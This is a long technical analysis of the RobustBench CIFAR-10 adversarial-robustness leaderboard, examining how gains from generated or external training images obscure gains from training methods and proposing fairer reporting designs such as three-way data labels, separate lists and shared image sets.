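**Training length.** The data gain can more than double with longer training. In the 2020 experiments, external images added 3.31 points to a WRN-28-10 when the models with and without them both trained for 100 epochs, 6.57 points at 200 epochs and 8.25 at 400. The best length was 200 epochs with only the original images and 400 with external images, and the gain between those two best results was 7.61 points. It is defensible to compare the models either at equal epochs or at their own best lengths, but a paper has to specify which it did.

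Early stopping, which selects the network from the epoch with the best validation score, has an even larger effect. With 400 epochs and 20 million EDM images, Wang and colleagues measured a data gain of 9.12 points when both networks used early stopping and 18.95 points when neither did. The gain was larger without early stopping because the network trained on the original images had fallen to 44.89% by the last epoch. As a training method, early stopping added 9.68 points on the original images and practically nothing with generated ones.

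The best batch size depends on the training data. Earlier work found 128 to be best for the original CIFAR-10 images, but with 5 million generated images Wang and colleagues got 63.90% at 128 and 65.50% at 2,048. Published settings don't always explain differences in results. The same paper reports both 64.05% and 65.21% for a WRN-28-10 trained with 5 million generated images, a batch size of 512 and 400 epochs. The share of generated images in each batch may have differed between the two experiments, since the paper uses 70% in some runs and 80% in others.

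Changing the activation function from ReLU to SiLU added 0.80 points on the original images and 1.13 with external ones. An entry labelled "WideResNet-28-10" may use either, so two entries with that label may differ by about a point for this reason alone. Newer entries are more likely to use SiLU, which can make a new method look better than it is when compared with an old published score.

Settings tuned for training with external data can handicap training without it, and vice versa. When Gowal and colleagues replaced their usual learning rate schedule with a cosine schedule, a WRN-28-10 lost 3.31 points on the original images but only 0.54 with external ones. This raised the apparent data gain from 7.61 to 10.38 points, although the images were the same. A fair comparison needs a similar amount of tuning for each combination being compared, but papers seldom report how many settings were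 tried. Their 2020 study involved more than 150 adversarially trained networks, so a new method tuned with only a few trial runs is at a disadvantage against its recipe.

Across repeated runs with different seeds, the standard deviation was 0.12 points for Wang and colleagues, who used generated images, and 0.39 for Rebuffi and colleagues, who did not. For a difference between two single runs to reach two standard deviations, it must exceed about 0.34 points at the first level of variation and 1.10 at the second. The gains from external images, generators and network size are well above both thresholds. The architecture gain of 0.38 points is large enough only if its runs were as consistent as the most consistent ones on record.

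Repeating runs reduces the noise, but detecting an interaction takes more runs than detecting a difference between two methods. With a standard deviation of 0.25 points per run, four runs of each method are enough for a gain of 0.4 points to exceed two standard errors. An interaction of the same size requires seven runs in each of the four cells, or 28 trained networks.

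## Whether large data gains hide weak training methods

In the matched comparisons so far, changing the loss function raised robust accuracy by less than two points, while most data gains were between 6 and 11 points. Numbers like these have led to a suspicion that the leaderboard's top scores have risen mainly because of additional images, and that new training methods have added little in the same years. If both are true, a model's rank is weak evidence of how good its training method is. Rebuffi and colleagues wrote in March 2021 that the gains from newer training techniques had "dramatically slowed down" over the previous two years, and Gowal and colleagues observed the same slowdown among models without additional data.

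### Trends within each data regime

In the April 2026 CIFAR-10 table, the best score for models trained only on the original training set rose by 0.95 points, from 57.14% in October 2020 to 58.09% in 2024. The best score for models trained with generated images rose by 9.13 points, from 64.58% in March 2021 to 73.71% in 2024. Larger networks don't explain the second rise, because it starts with a WideResNet-106-16 and ends with the slightly smaller WideResNet-94-16.

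Network size does distort the first trend, though. The 57.14% entry is a WRN-70-16 and the 58.09% entry a much smaller WRN-34-20, so the methods improved more than the scores suggest. The next table therefore keeps the network the same within each column. It gives the best score on RobustBench up to and including each year:

| Year | Original images only, WRN-34-10 | Generated images, WRN-28-10 |
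|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | none |
| 2019 | 53.08% | none |
| 2020 | 56.17% | none |
| 2021 | 56.94% | 63.38% |
| 2022 | 58.04% | 63.38% |
| 2023 | 58.04% | 67.31% |
| 2024 | 58.04% | 67.73% |

The original-set-only column rises by 14 points over the whole period, more than most gains from added data, but 12.1 of those points came by 2020. The 1.87 points gained since then are about twice the gain implied by the uncorrected trend. Models trained with generated images gained 4.35 points between 2021 and 2024, of which a new loss (Decoupled KL) contributed only 0.42.

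Leaderboard rank can be a poor measure of the training method. Gowal and colleagues used TRADES, a loss from 2019, and 100 million generated images to train a small network, ResNet-18. It reached 58.50%, higher than all 50 entries trained only on the original set, including two WRN-70-16s and several entries with newer losses. Without generated images, their ResNet-18 reached 50.64%.

### Results missing from the table

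The original-set-only trend also leaves out a better result from *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), in which a WRN-70-16 trained with CutMix on the original images alone reached 60.07%. This would rank 33rd on the current table, above Carmon and colleagues' network, which also trained on 500,000 external images.

Their smaller networks also did well. A WRN-34-20 reached 59.25%, 1.16 points above the 2024 leader of the same size, and a WRN-34-10 matched that leader's 58.09% at half the width. They used AutoAttack combined with a second attack, but this hardly affects the comparison, because results from the combination and from AutoAttack alone differ by at most 0.06 points for their four WideResNets on the table.

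With these results included, the original-set-only record rose by 2.93 points between October 2020 and March 2021. No later result in the table has beaten it, so the years after 2021 look even flatter.

However, few groups seem to have tried. Only two of the 50 original-set-only entries are as large as a WRN-70-16, and the later one dates from 2022 and scores 57.61%. Only three of the 50 are from 2023 or later. They come from two papers, and one of these, *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training*, is about efficiency, judging by its title. A group that wants a high rank has good reason to add generated images, since the "Extra data" column doesn't count them. We therefore can't tell from the table whether researchers looked for better ways to train on the 50,000 photographs and failed, or mostly stopped looking.

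The photographs themselves are unlikely to be the limit, since the generators behind the leading entries learned from the same 50,000.

### Robust overfitting

Some method gains may disappear with more training images because the method and the images solve the same problem. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and measured robust accuracy throughout. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy on the test set under a ten-step PGD attack reached 56.8%. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the network kept improving on its perturbed training images.

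Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. They found a similar drop of 6.7 points on CIFAR-100 and a drop of 22.8 points on ImageNet. Smoother learning rate schedules and changes to network size didn't prevent the overfitting.

The simplest remedy is early stopping. With it, the 2017 training method did as well as TRADES, whose published robust accuracy against the same kind of attack was 56.6%. That figure also came from a network saved partway through training. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.9% to 49.4%. They chose the best networks by their test scores, which slightly inflates the results for both methods but shouldn't change the comparison much.

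Most of the jump from 44.04% (Mądry and colleagues) to 53.08% (TRADES) in the table above probably came from stopping training at the right time rather than from the new loss. Rice and colleagues used the older loss with early stopping and reached 53.42%. Their network, a WRN-34-20, is twice as wide, but the same widening gained Rebuffi and colleagues only 0.56 points.

Several other techniques also reduce robust overfitting or its effects:

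- **Weight averaging** keeps a running average of the network's weights, $\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta$, and uses $\theta'$ for testing. With $\tau = 0.999$, the average covers roughly the last thousand training steps.
- **Weight perturbation (AWP)** trains the network to keep its loss low even when its weights change slightly, which narrows the gap between training and test images.
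- **CutMix** keeps robust accuracy level after the learning rate drops, although it doesn't raise the peak by itself.
- **Additional images** can remove the problem completely. Rebuffi and colleagues saw no robust overfitting with 500,000 external images or with images from DDPM, but it persisted with images from BigGAN and from a third generator called VDVAE.

Some of these techniques depend on each other. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots of one network from different points in a CutMix run. The snapshots had about the same robust accuracy, but on the 10,000 test images, each made an average of 888 errors that the other two did not. Averaging their weights works much like combining their predictions, so many of these errors cancel out. This helps only if the later snapshots are as good as the earlier ones, and robust overfitting makes them worse.

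Without weight averaging, CutMix lowers the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained on the original images from 53.66% to about 52.5%, but with weight averaging it gives the 3.06-point gain reported earlier. This helps explain why Rice and colleagues and two later groups had found that stronger augmentation did not help in adversarial training.

A method that helps only by reducing robust overfitting stops helping once additional images have removed the overfitting. Early stopping is the clearest example, since Wang and colleagues found that its large benefit vanished with generated images. A method that works in another way should still help when images are added. Weight averaging added 0.78 points on the original images in these experiments and 0.73 points with external images in the 2020 experiments of Gowal and colleagues, so additional images don't seem to replace it.

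### Method gains after adding images

The two-by-two experiments in the previous section gave mixed results. TRADES kept its advantage when external images were added, MART lost it, and the gain from Decoupled KL shrank. CutMix did worst, but only under the perturbation limit that most of the leaderboard uses. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained networks against an attacker who is limited by the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the $\ell_2$ norm) and can therefore change a few color values a lot. The table gives the gain from CutMix in each case:

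| Perturbation limit | Network | Original images only | With 1 million DDPM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WRN-28-10 | 3.06 | 0.00 |
| $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | WRN-70-16 | 2.90 | 0.62 |
| $\ell_2$, 128/255 | WRN-28-10 | 3.56 | 1.32 |
| $\ell_2$, 128/255 | WRN-70-16 | 2.16 | 2.07 |

The larger network keeps more of the gain under both limits, and nearly all of it under the $\ell_2$ limit. This may be because a small network already has difficulty fitting the generated images. Whether a method still helps after images are added therefore depends on the network and the threat model as well as on the method.

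On the leaderboard, AWP's WRN-34-10 scores 3.09 points more than the TRADES network of the same size when neither uses additional images. With external images, AWP's WRN-28-10 scores only 0.51 points more than the one from Carmon and colleagues. These comparisons are rougher because the training settings differ in both pairs, but such a large drop in AWP's advantage fits the idea that weight perturbation and additional images both reduce overfitting.

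Another method, GAIRAT, gives more weight to training images near the boundary between two classes. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, list it at 41.80% on a WRN-34-10 without extra images, 11.5 points below AWP. On RobustBench, where both methods use a WRN-28-10 with extra images, GAIRAT is only 0.4 points below AWP. This comparison isn't controlled, because GAIRAT's RobustBench entry uses a slightly smaller perturbation limit and the two tables may not use the same version of either method. Still, anyone who had seen only the results without extra images would have expected a much larger difference.

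Training methods often get very similar scores when the images and the network are the same. Three papers on the leaderboard each have a WRN-28-10 trained with one million generated images, and their scores are 60.73%, 60.97% and 61.04%. *Fixing Data Augmentation* has the lowest of these scores and *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* has the highest, but on a WRN-70-16 *Fixing Data Augmentation* scores higher, at 64.20% against 63.35%. The WRN-28-10 scores are therefore too close to show which method is better.

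### Using data well is also progress

Achieving a large data gain takes more than adding images, because many ways of adding them barely work. When Rebuffi and colleagues added a million generated images to the training of a WRN-28-10, images from VDVAE raised robust accuracy by 1.07 points, those from BigGAN by 1.55 and those from DDPM by 6.29. They also had to find the right share of generated images for each generator. According to Gowal and colleagues, many researchers had believed before these experiments that generated images lacked the variety to train better classifiers. The discovery that these images help adversarial training so much was about training, even if it appears as a data gain.

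Carmon and colleagues' use of unlabeled photographs was a similar discovery. It required a way to choose and label the images as well as the images themselves. On this view, the field made most of its progress after 2020 by learning what to train on, and the rising scores correctly reflect that work.

This is a good objection to the claim that the field has made no progress, but it doesn't make rank a good measure of training methods in the narrower sense of loss, attack and schedule. It also matters less for later entries that mostly reuse ways of generating and labeling images that others discovered.

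### How far scale can go with one training method

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, came close to testing what happens when everything except the training method improves. They kept the TRADES loss, attack and weight averaging of Wang and colleagues, and trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings with FIDs between 1.65 and 35.54.

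Their main formula predicts the test loss $L$ from the number of parameters $N$, the number of training images $D$ and the FID of those images, $F$:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B(1+F)^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E(1+F)^{\epsilon}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as it trains on more images. The third sets a lower limit that neither change can reduce, but a better generator can.

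Bartoldson and colleagues fitted $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 40 runs with the best generator, and then $\zeta$ and $\epsilon$ to runs with three others. The formula also predicted the losses well for two sets of images they had left out of the fit. It worked poorly for the set with the worst FID, so they tried a more complicated formula that covers all seven sets and reached similar conclusions.

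Each network saw nearly every image only once, so a larger $D$ means both more images and longer training, and the formula's second term can't separate their effects. Judging by the fixed-length runs of Wang and colleagues, much of the effect assigned to data quantity probably comes from longer training.

#### Quality, quantity and compute

The fitted formula also gives the best way to divide compute between network size and number of images. With good images, ten times the compute should go into a network about 3 times as large and about 3.3 times as many images. With the worst images, a simpler fit gives a network about 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images, so additional images are less valuable when their quality is low.

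By this standard, the previous record holder, Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16, was too large for its training compute. With the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with less than a third as many parameters, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy, up from 70.69%. They used no new loss, although newer image generators may account for part of the gain. The 0.90-point gain is about twice the 0.44 points that Cui and colleagues gained from their new loss on a WRN-28-10 with generated images.

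The step from 71.59% to the record of 73.71% came from a larger network and longer training. If the previous record holder trained for 2,000 epochs, the new one used roughly seven times as much compute as the WRN-82-8. At that rate, a method gain of 0.4 points equals the gain from about 40% more compute. This crude estimate from two networks suggests that a small method gain can be valuable at this scale, provided the method still produces it there.

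#### The predicted ceiling

For images with an FID of 1.76, about the best that current generators produce, the predicted loss levels off at about 0.55. For a perfect generator it levels off at about 0.5, which Bartoldson and colleagues convert to a robust accuracy near 90%. They estimate that reaching that accuracy, even with unlimited perfect images, would take about $10^{30}$ floating-point operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for the record network. Their data end below $10^{21}$, so the estimate extrapolates across at least nine orders of magnitude and its exact value is unreliable. It still clearly indicates that the compute required becomes impractical long before scale alone solves the problem.

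Bartoldson and colleagues also checked whether people do better than the record network. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that the network got wrong. Assuming they would have recognized all the others, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three people are a small sample, and the assumption is generous. The team also classed 727 of the images as invalid, for reasons such as the original object being unrecognizable or looking like something else. Without those images, the record network scores 79.49%.

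They conclude that real progress now needs more efficient training algorithms and better architectures. Their experiments support the claim that scale becomes impractical with today's method, but don't show how much a new method would help, because the method was never varied. A better one might lower the floor, or reach the same accuracy with a smaller network and fewer images. Testing this would require repeating some of these runs with a different loss.

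Evidence from other kinds of robustness doesn't settle the question either. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models against visible changes of unlimited size, such as masks and style shifts. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point drop. Larger models also tended to have more training data, so these figures don't isolate the effect of either factor. The researchers are inconsistent about training methods, giving training objectives a decisive role in the abstract but saying in the introduction that the type of training made little difference compared with data quality and model size.

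### How recent papers test new methods

New training methods now mostly appear in papers that use small networks and no additional images. A recent example is RPAT, by Wang and Liu, who noticed that successful attacks on an adversarially trained network change its class scores less than unsuccessful ones do. They concluded that the network is already too insensitive to the perturbations in the successfully attacked images, which leaves the boundary between classes in the wrong place.

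RPAT adds a penalty to the usual loss, based on the class scores of the clean image, the attacked image and the image halfway between them. The penalty is zero if the first half of the perturbation changes the scores exactly as much as the second half does. This encourages the scores to change steadily between the clean and attacked images, whereas earlier methods encouraged them to stay the same.

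Wang and Liu added RPAT to several existing methods. On CIFAR-10, with AutoAttack and the usual limit, the results were:

| Network | Existing method | Before | With RPAT | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Mądry and colleagues | 46.74% | 48.00% | 1.26 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 47.62% | 47.47% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 46.70% | 47.03% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-18 | Consistency-AT | 47.72% | 48.98% | 1.26 |
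| PreActResNet-18 | ReBAT | 50.72% | 51.00% | 0.28 |
| WRN-34-10 | ReBAT | 54.78% | 54.97% | 0.19 |
| WRN-34-10 | ReBAT with CutMix | 55.64% | 55.79% | 0.15 |

The scores are averages of three runs. The last three gains, on the strongest starting points, are small enough to be noise. RPAT is mainly meant to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy, and it does better there. On the WRN-34-10 with ReBAT, it raised clean accuracy from 85.25% to 86.76% without lowering robust accuracy.

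Wang and Liu report that RPAT beats 12 earlier methods in this balance, but their comparison leaves out the best WRN-34-10s trained on the original images alone. Their highest robust accuracy is 55.79%, while the leaderboard has had a WRN-34-10 at 58.04% since 2022, and Rebuffi and colleagues reached 58.09% in 2021. Wang and Liu also list AWP at 53.32%, although its RobustBench entry with the same network scores 56.17%, probably because that entry combines AWP with TRADES. A new method can therefore look like the state of the art in its own paper while trailing older results from the same data regime by more than two points.

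These experiments don't show how much RPAT would improve a large network trained with generated images, but there is some reason to expect a smaller gain. Wang and Liu point out that networks trained with RPAT show little robust overfitting. With the method of Mądry and colleagues on a ResNet-18, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.00% at the best point in training and 47.60% at the end. If part of RPAT's gain comes from preventing overfitting, generated images may already provide that part.

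Small experiments are understandable, since few groups have the compute to train a large network for hundreds of epochs. Researchers also compare most methods this way. Wang and Liu could take many of the scores for the 12 competing methods from earlier papers that used the same two networks. Cui and colleagues' tests of Decoupled KL, with and without generated images, remain an exception.

The leaderboard doesn't fill this gap either. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 table had no entries from papers dated 2025 or 2026, so it didn't rank the newest methods.

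## Ways of reporting results that keep data and method apart

A leaderboard can separate data from method by describing each entry more fully or by restricting what entries may change. Fuller descriptions take little effort and work for existing models. Restrictions require new training runs, but they deliberately produce the matched comparisons that occur only by chance in today's table.

### Labels for source, number and compute

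The smallest change would replace the yes/no "Extra data" column with a three-way mark: none, generated or external. A researcher who used only the 50,000 original images could then find comparable results with one filter. Of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, 50 would be marked "none", 24 "generated" and 24 "external", if the MeanSparse models get the same mark as the networks they modify and the two ensembles count as external because they include a ResNet-152. The change would require one new value in the submission file and some reading to re-mark old entries.

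Without a rule about generators, a team could easily abuse the new mark by sampling images from a generator trained on ImageNet and choosing "generated". Submitters would therefore have to name the generator and the labeling classifier, and state what each was trained on. The mark is also coarse, since robust accuracy in the "generated" group ranges from 55.54% to 73.71%.

A numeric column for image count looks more precise, but it can lead readers to conclude wrongly that the number of images explains the ranking. In the top ten, the first three entries depend on 300 million generated images, the next five on 50 million and the last two on 20 million, so sorting by image count would leave the order unchanged. However, the entries with more images also had larger networks or longer training. When training length was fixed, Wang and colleagues found a difference of only 0.26 points between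 20 and 50 million images.

Image counts are easy to manipulate too. Someone could generate 300 million images, keep the best million and report one million. Rebuffi and colleagues openly filtered on a smaller scale, keeping one million of five million samples. A useful column would give the number of images generated, the number kept and the number actually used in training.

A compute column would show how much of a gain might come from a larger network or longer training, but it needs a fixed unit. Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 in 2.5 hours and the much larger WRN-70-16 in 6 hours, on the same 32 processor cores. The larger network took 2.4 times as many hours but required roughly 7 times as many arithmetic operations. Hours also depend on the hardware, so operations are the better unit for comparing results from different research groups.

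If it trained for 2,000 epochs, the WRN-70-16 at rank 5 used about 6 times as many operations as the WRN-28-10s at ranks 9 and 10. The WRN-82-8 at rank 3 used about as many as rank 5, and the leader used roughly 40 times as many as ranks 9 and 10. From the lowest of these three compute levels to the highest, the best known scores are 67.73%, 71.59% and 73.71%. The 71.07% entry at rank 4 can't be assigned to a level because RobustBench doesn't list its training length.

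Groups could understate their compute by reporting only the final run. Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for every setting and kept the one with the better validation score, which doubles the compute used. Tuning runs and training the generator can add much more.

### The top ten with new labels

The next table adds the three-way mark to RobustBench's top ten and compares each entry with a closely related one in the same list. The last column gives the difference in robust accuracy, using each model's lowest recorded score.

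| Rank | Robust accuracy | Current mark | Three-way mark | Main change from a related entry | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.71% | No | Generated | Larger network and more compute than rank 3 | +2.12 |
| 2 | 73.10% | Yes | Generated | MeanSparse operator added to rank 1 | −0.61 |
| 3 | 71.59% | No | Generated | Smaller network, longer training than rank 5 | +0.90 |
| 4 | 71.07% | No | Generated | Different architecture from rank 5 | +0.38 |
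| 5 | 70.69% | No | Generated | Larger network and more images than rank 10 | +3.38 |
| 6 | 69.71% | Yes | External (probably) | Ensemble, compared with rank 5 | −0.98 |
| 7 | 68.94% | Yes | Generated | MeanSparse operator added to rank 4 | −2.13 |
| 8 | 68.06% | Yes | External (probably) | Ensemble, compared with rank 5 | −2.63 |
| 9 | 67.73% | No | Generated | New loss, otherwise like rank 10 | +0.42 |
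| 10 | 67.31% | No | Generated | Starting point | – |

Only the entry at rank 9, Decoupled KL, tests a new training loss against a closely matched baseline. A list that ranked training methods by their gain over a matched baseline would put Decoupled KL first and leave out most of the other entries.

The table also changes how the MeanSparse entries should be interpreted. Under AutoAttack alone, the operator seems to add 1.57 points to the rank 1 network and 1.01 to the rank 4 network. Under a stronger attack that works around the operator, both modified networks score below the originals. Their high ranks come almost entirely from their base networks, and a "base model" column would make this clear.

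The ensembles were designed to improve accuracy on clean images, where they score about 2 points higher than rank 5, but they are less robust. RobustBench's footnotes don't name the robust network inside either ensemble, so rank 5 is only a likely reference. Comparing them with rank 4, the other candidate in the table, would make both differences 0.38 points worse.

### Separate ranked lists

In 2021, Gowal and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 leaderboard into the five best entries without external data and the five best with it. The first list ran from 57.14% down to 53.74%, and the second from 65.87% to 59.64%. Their own model, trained on generated images, reached 66.10%. They counted it as using no external data, and it beat the previous leader in that setting by 8.96 points. If the leaderboard were split the same way today, models trained on generated images would fill the top of the list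 without external data.

Three lists avoid this. With the ensembles left out, their first five places are:

| Place | Original images only | Generated images | External data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.09% (WRN-34-20) | 73.71% (WRN-94-16) | 66.56% (WRN-70-16) |
| 2 | 58.04% (WRN-34-10) | 73.10% (WRN-94-16, MeanSparse) | 65.87% (WRN-70-16) |
| 3 | 57.81% (WRN-34-10) | 71.59% (WRN-82-8) | 65.79% (WRN-A4) |
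| 4 | 57.71% (WRN-34-20) | 71.07% (RaWRN-70-16) | 64.20% (WRN-70-16 with an added block) |
| 5 | 57.61% (WRN-70-16) | 70.69% (WRN-70-16) | 62.83% (WRN-34-10) |

The first list has entirely different leaders, but only 0.48 points separate first place from fifth. Differences that small can easily come from chance, so the list identifies a group of good methods without establishing their order. Only the Decoupled KL paper has an entry in both the overall top ten and the top ten for original images only, ranking ninth in one and eighth in the other.

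Network size still varies within each list. Twenty of the 50 models in the original-only group are WRN-34-10s, which is enough to rank models of a single size. Most other combinations of network and data regime contain only a few models.

Separate lists are easy to set up, and a list for original images would give groups a reason to train large networks on those images again. But every new list creates another first place, so a group with an unremarkable method could look for the list with the least competition and announce a record there.

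### A shared image set and paired results

If every method were trained on the same generated images, differences between generators would no longer affect the comparison. Gowal and colleagues have already published a suitable set, the million DDPM images they used, which takes up only about 3 gigabytes uncompressed.

The leaderboard has a rough example of the comparison such a set would allow. Two papers each report results for a PreActResNet-18 and a WRN-28-10 trained with one million generated images. *Helper-based Adversarial Training* scored 0.43 points higher than *Fixing Data Augmentation* on the smaller network and 0.24 points higher on the larger one. The footnotes don't show whether both used the same images and settings, but if they did, these differences would suggest a small method gain that shrinks as the network grows.

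A shared set would need fixed labels and a fixed proportion of generated images per batch, because tuning either can raise the score. The rules would also have to forbid selecting a subset, or submitters could pick images that resemble the test photographs. Methods might adapt to flaws in DDPM images that newer generators don't have, so the organizers would have to replace the set occasionally and retrain the baselines.

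Even a good shared set shows only how a method performs in one data regime. Requiring results both with and without additional images would show whether the method's gain holds in both cases, as in the two-by-two experiments with TRADES and MART. This is the only design discussed here that measures all three of the data gain, the method gain and their interaction.

This design also needs the most compute. With the settings and 32 cores that Gowal and colleagues used, the 28 runs needed to detect an interaction of 0.4 points would take about 70 hours for a WRN-28-10. A ResNet-18 trains in 22 minutes on the same hardware, so 28 runs would take about 10 hours. A leaderboard could require the full set of runs on a small network and a single pair of runs on a large one.

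The rule would have to fix the network and the training length as well. On ImageNet, Gowal and colleagues measured the benefit of 5 million generated images in three settings:

| Network | Epochs | Without generated images | With generated images | Data gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 40.04% | 42.31% | 2.27 |
| ResNet-152 | 200 | 44.44% | 45.30% | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50 | 200 | 42.57% | 42.75% | 0.18 |

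Longer training reduced the data gain here, but on CIFAR-10 it increased the gain from external images. A group that chooses its own training length could therefore make the data gain look large or small. It could also make a new method look better by tuning it more carefully than the baseline. Both practices would be easier to notice if groups published their training code and the number of settings they tried.

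### How MLPerf and DataComp divide the work

Benchmarks in other parts of machine learning use similar restrictions. MLPerf Training measures how long a computer system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. For example, the image task in MLPerf (2020) required a ResNet to reach 74.9% on ImageNet. All submitters use the same dataset and target accuracy, but they choose between two divisions.

MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes the Closed division as an "apples-to-apples" comparison of hardware and software, in which everyone uses the reference implementation's model. The Open division allows other models. According to Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction*, Closed submissions must also keep the reference preprocessing and training method, while Open ones may change the optimizer.

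MLPerf's Closed division separates a system's speed from the choice of model. Its Open division doesn't separate architecture from training method, since an entry may change both, and neither division lets the dataset vary. Copying the two divisions would therefore not separate data gains from method gains on RobustBench. A closed division for robustness would have to fix the images, the network and the training length but, unlike MLPerf's, leave the training method free.

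MLPerf's rules for comparing results would transfer more easily. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require any text, table or figure that compares results to identify differences in version, division and category. Under a similar rule, a paper that printed 73.71% beside 58.09% would have to mention the 300 million generated images. Authors could still ignore the rule, but reviewers could cite it.

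MLPerf also averages results over several runs to reduce the effect of chance, though MLCommons warns that they still vary by roughly 2.5% for imaging tasks and 5% for others. If a system reaches the target in fewer epochs than the reference with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts its time to the expected number of epochs, so a lucky run brings no advantage. MLPerf's submission rules require source code for replication, and a review committee oversees publication. RobustBench reruns the attack on each submitted network but doesn't repeat the training, so it has no comparable protection against a lucky seed.

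DataComp, a benchmark for building collections of captioned images, varies the training data and keeps the architecture and training settings the same for everyone. According to LAION's *Announcing DataComp*, participants assemble a training set, use the organizers' code to train CLIP (a model that matches images to text) on it, and test the model on 38 tasks. In one track they may only filter a pool supplied by the organizers, while in the other they may bring any outside data that doesn't overlap with the test tasks.

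The filtering track measures only how well groups choose data, because everyone starts from the same pool. Results in the second track also depend on access to data, so a group with a better private collection could win despite choosing less well. *DataComp-LM* applies a similar design to language models, with one track for filtering and one for mixing data sources.

DataComp has four scales, with pools ranging from 12.8 million to 12.8 billion image-text pairs and training runs taking from about 4 to 40,000 GPU hours. Small groups can therefore take part at the smaller scales without competing against the largest budgets. The organizers also removed near-duplicates of the test images from the pool, according to slides from DataComp (2023). Doing the same with generated images would partly reduce the worry that they are too close to test photographs, although the result would depend on the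 similarity threshold.

A robustness version of DataComp would fix the training method (TRADES), the architecture (WRN-28-10) and the number of epochs, and participants would submit sets of generated images. The results would rank the datasets only for that recipe. Fixing the share of generated images in training would disadvantage some generators, because the best share differs between them. Training methods would still need a separate leaderboard.

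### Proposals from robustness researchers

Pan and colleagues called in 2025 for revised evaluation protocols and more transparency because they were concerned about generated images that resemble test images. Two members of the same group, Pan and Yao, followed with a concrete protocol in *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which compared 21 training methods on CIFAR-10 under one set of rules and banned external data and generated images. Most of the methods use fast adversarial training, which saves time by computing each attack in a single step where the standard method takes several.

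Pan and Yao trained every CIFAR-10 model, a ResNet-18, for 100 epochs with the same optimizer, batch size and basic augmentation. They set aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images to choose the best checkpoint, and averaged results over three runs. They also reported GPU time and peak memory alongside accuracy. They report that all 63 CIFAR-10 runs took about 52 GPU hours, an amount of compute available to many academic groups.

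The comparison used the same images, network and number of epochs for each method. Standard multi-step training with weight averaging reached 50.49% accuracy under AutoAttack in 7,027 seconds, while a single-step method called NuAT reached 50.10% in 2,937 seconds. This result is much more useful than a rank because it shows the time saved under the same training conditions.

Settings that are fixed across methods can still favor some of them. Pan and Yao argue that weight averaging and label smoothing, which softens the training labels, favor no method because every method gets them. But in experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix helped only with weight averaging, which suggests that a shared setting can favor one method. Pan and Yao's table also includes a version of standard training that appears to lack weight averaging and scores 44.33%. The 6.16-point gap between this version and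 the one with weight averaging is larger than most differences between methods, so the claim that fast methods "match or surpass" standard training depends heavily on which version is the baseline. On CIFAR-10, none of the fast methods beat the version with weight averaging.

Rankings can also change between datasets. NuAT has the second-highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 but the lowest on CIFAR-100, at 14.41%. Since Pan and Yao reimplemented every method, including some they had helped to invent, another method's poor score could be due to their code. They published the code, so the inventors of other methods can check it.

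The benchmark isolates the method gain for small networks trained on original images. It doesn't test whether the gain would remain after adding generated images, and it excludes methods designed to use such images well. Pan and Yao would need a second track, in which all methods share the same set of generated images, to test whether the gain remains.

VanillaBench instead keeps the existing models and compares each with several reference points. For clean accuracy, Bunzel used the best ordinary classifier, the median, the best up to the same year and one with a matching architecture. On CIFAR-10, the average gap is 12.01 points against the best classifier and 7.59 against one with a matching architecture, so part of the apparent loss in accuracy from robustness comes from comparing different networks.

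The same idea would work for robust accuracy. The Decoupled KL model at rank 9 is 9.64 points above the best model in the table trained only on original images. It is 1.17 points above the best single network trained with external data, and 0.42 points above a model trained with the older loss on the same network and number of generated images. Reporting all three differences would keep readers from mistaking the 9.64 points for a method gain.

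Reference points require no training but depend on good matches and correct labels. About half of Bunzel's architecture matches are substitutes, because nobody had published an ordinary score for the exact network. His references without extra data also depend on the unreliable flag from Papers with Code. On all four leaderboards, the best of these references equals the best overall. Authors could also choose the reference that makes their results look best, unless the leaderboard requires all of them.

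### Changes at RobustBench

RobustBench had adopted none of these designs by April 2026. Its CIFAR-10 table still had a single ranked list and a yes/no column. Carlini's *Initial Query* includes an older copy of the table in a test question for language models, and that copy has the same columns. It dates from when the highest score was 71.07%, so the format has stayed the same through at least one change of leader.

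Bunzel's July 2026 study still used the yes/no field and found no RobustBench model newer than 2024. There is no sign of a change since then. The maintainers could add a three-way mark without waiting for new submissions, but they would have to check the papers wherever the footnotes give too little detail.
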